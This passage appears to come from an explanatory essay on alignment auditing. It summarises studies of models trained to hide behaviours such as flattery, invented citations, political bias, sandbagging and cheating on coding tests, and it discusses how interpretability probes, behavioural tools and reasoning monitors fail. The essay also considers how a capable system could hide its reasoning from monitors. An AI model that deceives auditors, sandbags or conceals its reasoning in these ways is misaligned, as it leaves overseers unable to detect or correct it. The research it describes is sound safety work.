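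That is encouraging, but it covers only one model, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the exercise. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to investigate. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment* reports that one agent, using tools like the human teams', found the root cause of a model's misalignment in 10–13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of several investigations raised this to 42%. A different agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, according to Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

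Suppose that an audit never accuses an innocent model. If it detects 13% of hidden goals, it misses the other 87%, so a clean result is only about 1.15 times as likely for an innocent model as for one with a hidden goal. If it detects 42%, the ratio is about 1.7. If it succeeds three times in four, as the human teams did, the ratio is 4. An owner who initially put the chance of a hidden goal at 1 in 10 would still put it at about 1 in 37 after a clean result from that last audit.

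### Asking questions and looking inside

Sheshadri and colleagues tested many more models and tools. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. The behaviours included flattery, inventing citations, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator could talk to each model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

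With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful tools were behavioural ones that used a second AI model to send the model under investigation a wide variety of prompts. The best three raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that examined or altered activations helped less. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had been through the more effective training against confessing, the investigator did three or four percentage points worse with them than without.

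One internal tool altered a model's activations to make it more honest. The success rate fell to 22.3%, because models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator wasted its time on them. (People who relied on the rack had the same problem.)

Internal tools did sometimes help the investigator uncover a behaviour it had missed through conversation alone. One model was critical of laws to regulate AI but showed it only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in eight with a tool that separates activations into recognisable topics. But with two of the behavioural tools it succeeded in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped the investigator discover this, but with a behavioural tool it succeeded in 14 or 15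 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the model.

The investigator sometimes failed even when it had the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. A tool that examined the model's internals picked out topics about the input and output of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. It failed because it hadn't thought of the right hypothesis, and the tenants could fail in the same way.

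Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found much the same ranking in a simpler task. The researchers trained models to use certain knowledge while denying that they had it. One model, for instance, gave advice suited to a woman but denied knowing the user's sex. The best behavioural techniques revealed the secret more than 90% of the time for two of the three kinds of model. Reading the models' activations also helped, but less than the behavioural techniques did.

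Cywiński and colleagues suggest a reason. A model can refuse to answer a direct question without using the secret, so its activations at that moment may contain no trace of it. Similarly, a system with a bad goal that behaves well out of habit might show no trace of that goal. If it decides each time that good behaviour will serve its plans, inspection should in principle be able to find some sign of this. If it acts out of habit, an auditor may have to catch it in a situation where its bad goal makes a difference, which the tests were already trying to do.

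How much internal tools help also depends on what the auditor is looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with a planted bias about patients' race, gender or age. All three internal methods helped auditors find racial bias, but one of them reduced success on age bias by 21 percentage points. The more often a model mentioned its bias in writing, the more often auditors tended to find it by questioning alone (a correlation of 0.79). A system capable of a treacherous turn would try to avoid such disclosures.

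### When some of the suspects are innocent

Every model in AuditBench was concealing something, so the investigator could never wrongly accuse a model that wasn't. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes a more realistic task. One team prepared five models, two of which were *sandbagging*, which means concealing an ability by doing badly in tests. Another team had to say which ones were sandbagging.

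The auditors spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes, which are simple detectors trained to recognise patterns in activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three innocent models. Random guessing would have classified 2.5 models correctly on average. At these rates, an accusation would be evidence of innocence, but five models are too few to give reliable rates.

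Probes did better than the behavioural methods, and correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models. But they also reacted to harmless oddities in models that weren't sandbagging, and the auditors found it hard to judge how far to trust them. False alarms matter as much as missed detections. Suppose a probe raises an alarm for 80% of systems with bad goals. If it also does so for 10% of systems with good goals, a bad system is 8 times as likely as a good one to trigger it. If it does so for 60% of them, a bad system is only about 1.3 times as likely to trigger it.

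In a second phase, the auditors could retrain the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of every sandbagger. But it also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so a sudden improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. Someone who only wants to know what a model can do may be able to use this method without working out which models are sandbagging. It is less useful for finding out a model's goals, because there is no similar way to draw them out and check the result.

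Nobody knows how well these success rates carry over to goals that a model acquires by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues think their planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. Taylor and colleagues think theirs may be harder to find than accidental ones, because a team trained the models to deceive auditors. An auditor who applies the rates to a new model is reasoning, like Paley's walker, from cases where people knew the answer to a case where nobody does.

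### Reading what a model writes to itself

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this text can be much easier to understand than activations. METR's investigators relied on it to learn what the agents at Hugging Face believed. But a model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its answer or action. Cywiński and colleagues cite research by Chen and others (2025) in which models used information they had received by accident, such as leaked test cases for a coding problem, without disclosing it.

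Written reasoning is better evidence when it reveals a bad motive than when it doesn't. If a model writes that it is refusing a harmful request only because the request looks like a test, we have good reason to expect it to comply elsewhere. If it writes nothing of the kind, the strength of the evidence depends on how often a model with that motive would write it down. Suppose a model that refuses only because it suspects a test writes this half the time, and one that would have refused anyway never does. A record without such a statement then favours the better motive by 2 to 1. Twenty such records might add little more, because the model might never write its suspicions down.

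Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. Taylor and colleagues expect that a system that reasons about how to sandbag may be easier to catch, but they designed their game for future systems that may not need to write anything down to do so. Bostrom thought a capable enough system might realise that people were monitoring its thinking and adjust. He allowed that there might be a brief period between when a system first thinks of deceiving people and when it learns to hide the thought.

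Models that often remark on being in a test aren't hiding that suspicion, so developers can still learn something from what they write. If a later model stops making such remarks, its developers will have to find out whether it no longer notices tests or only no longer mentions them.
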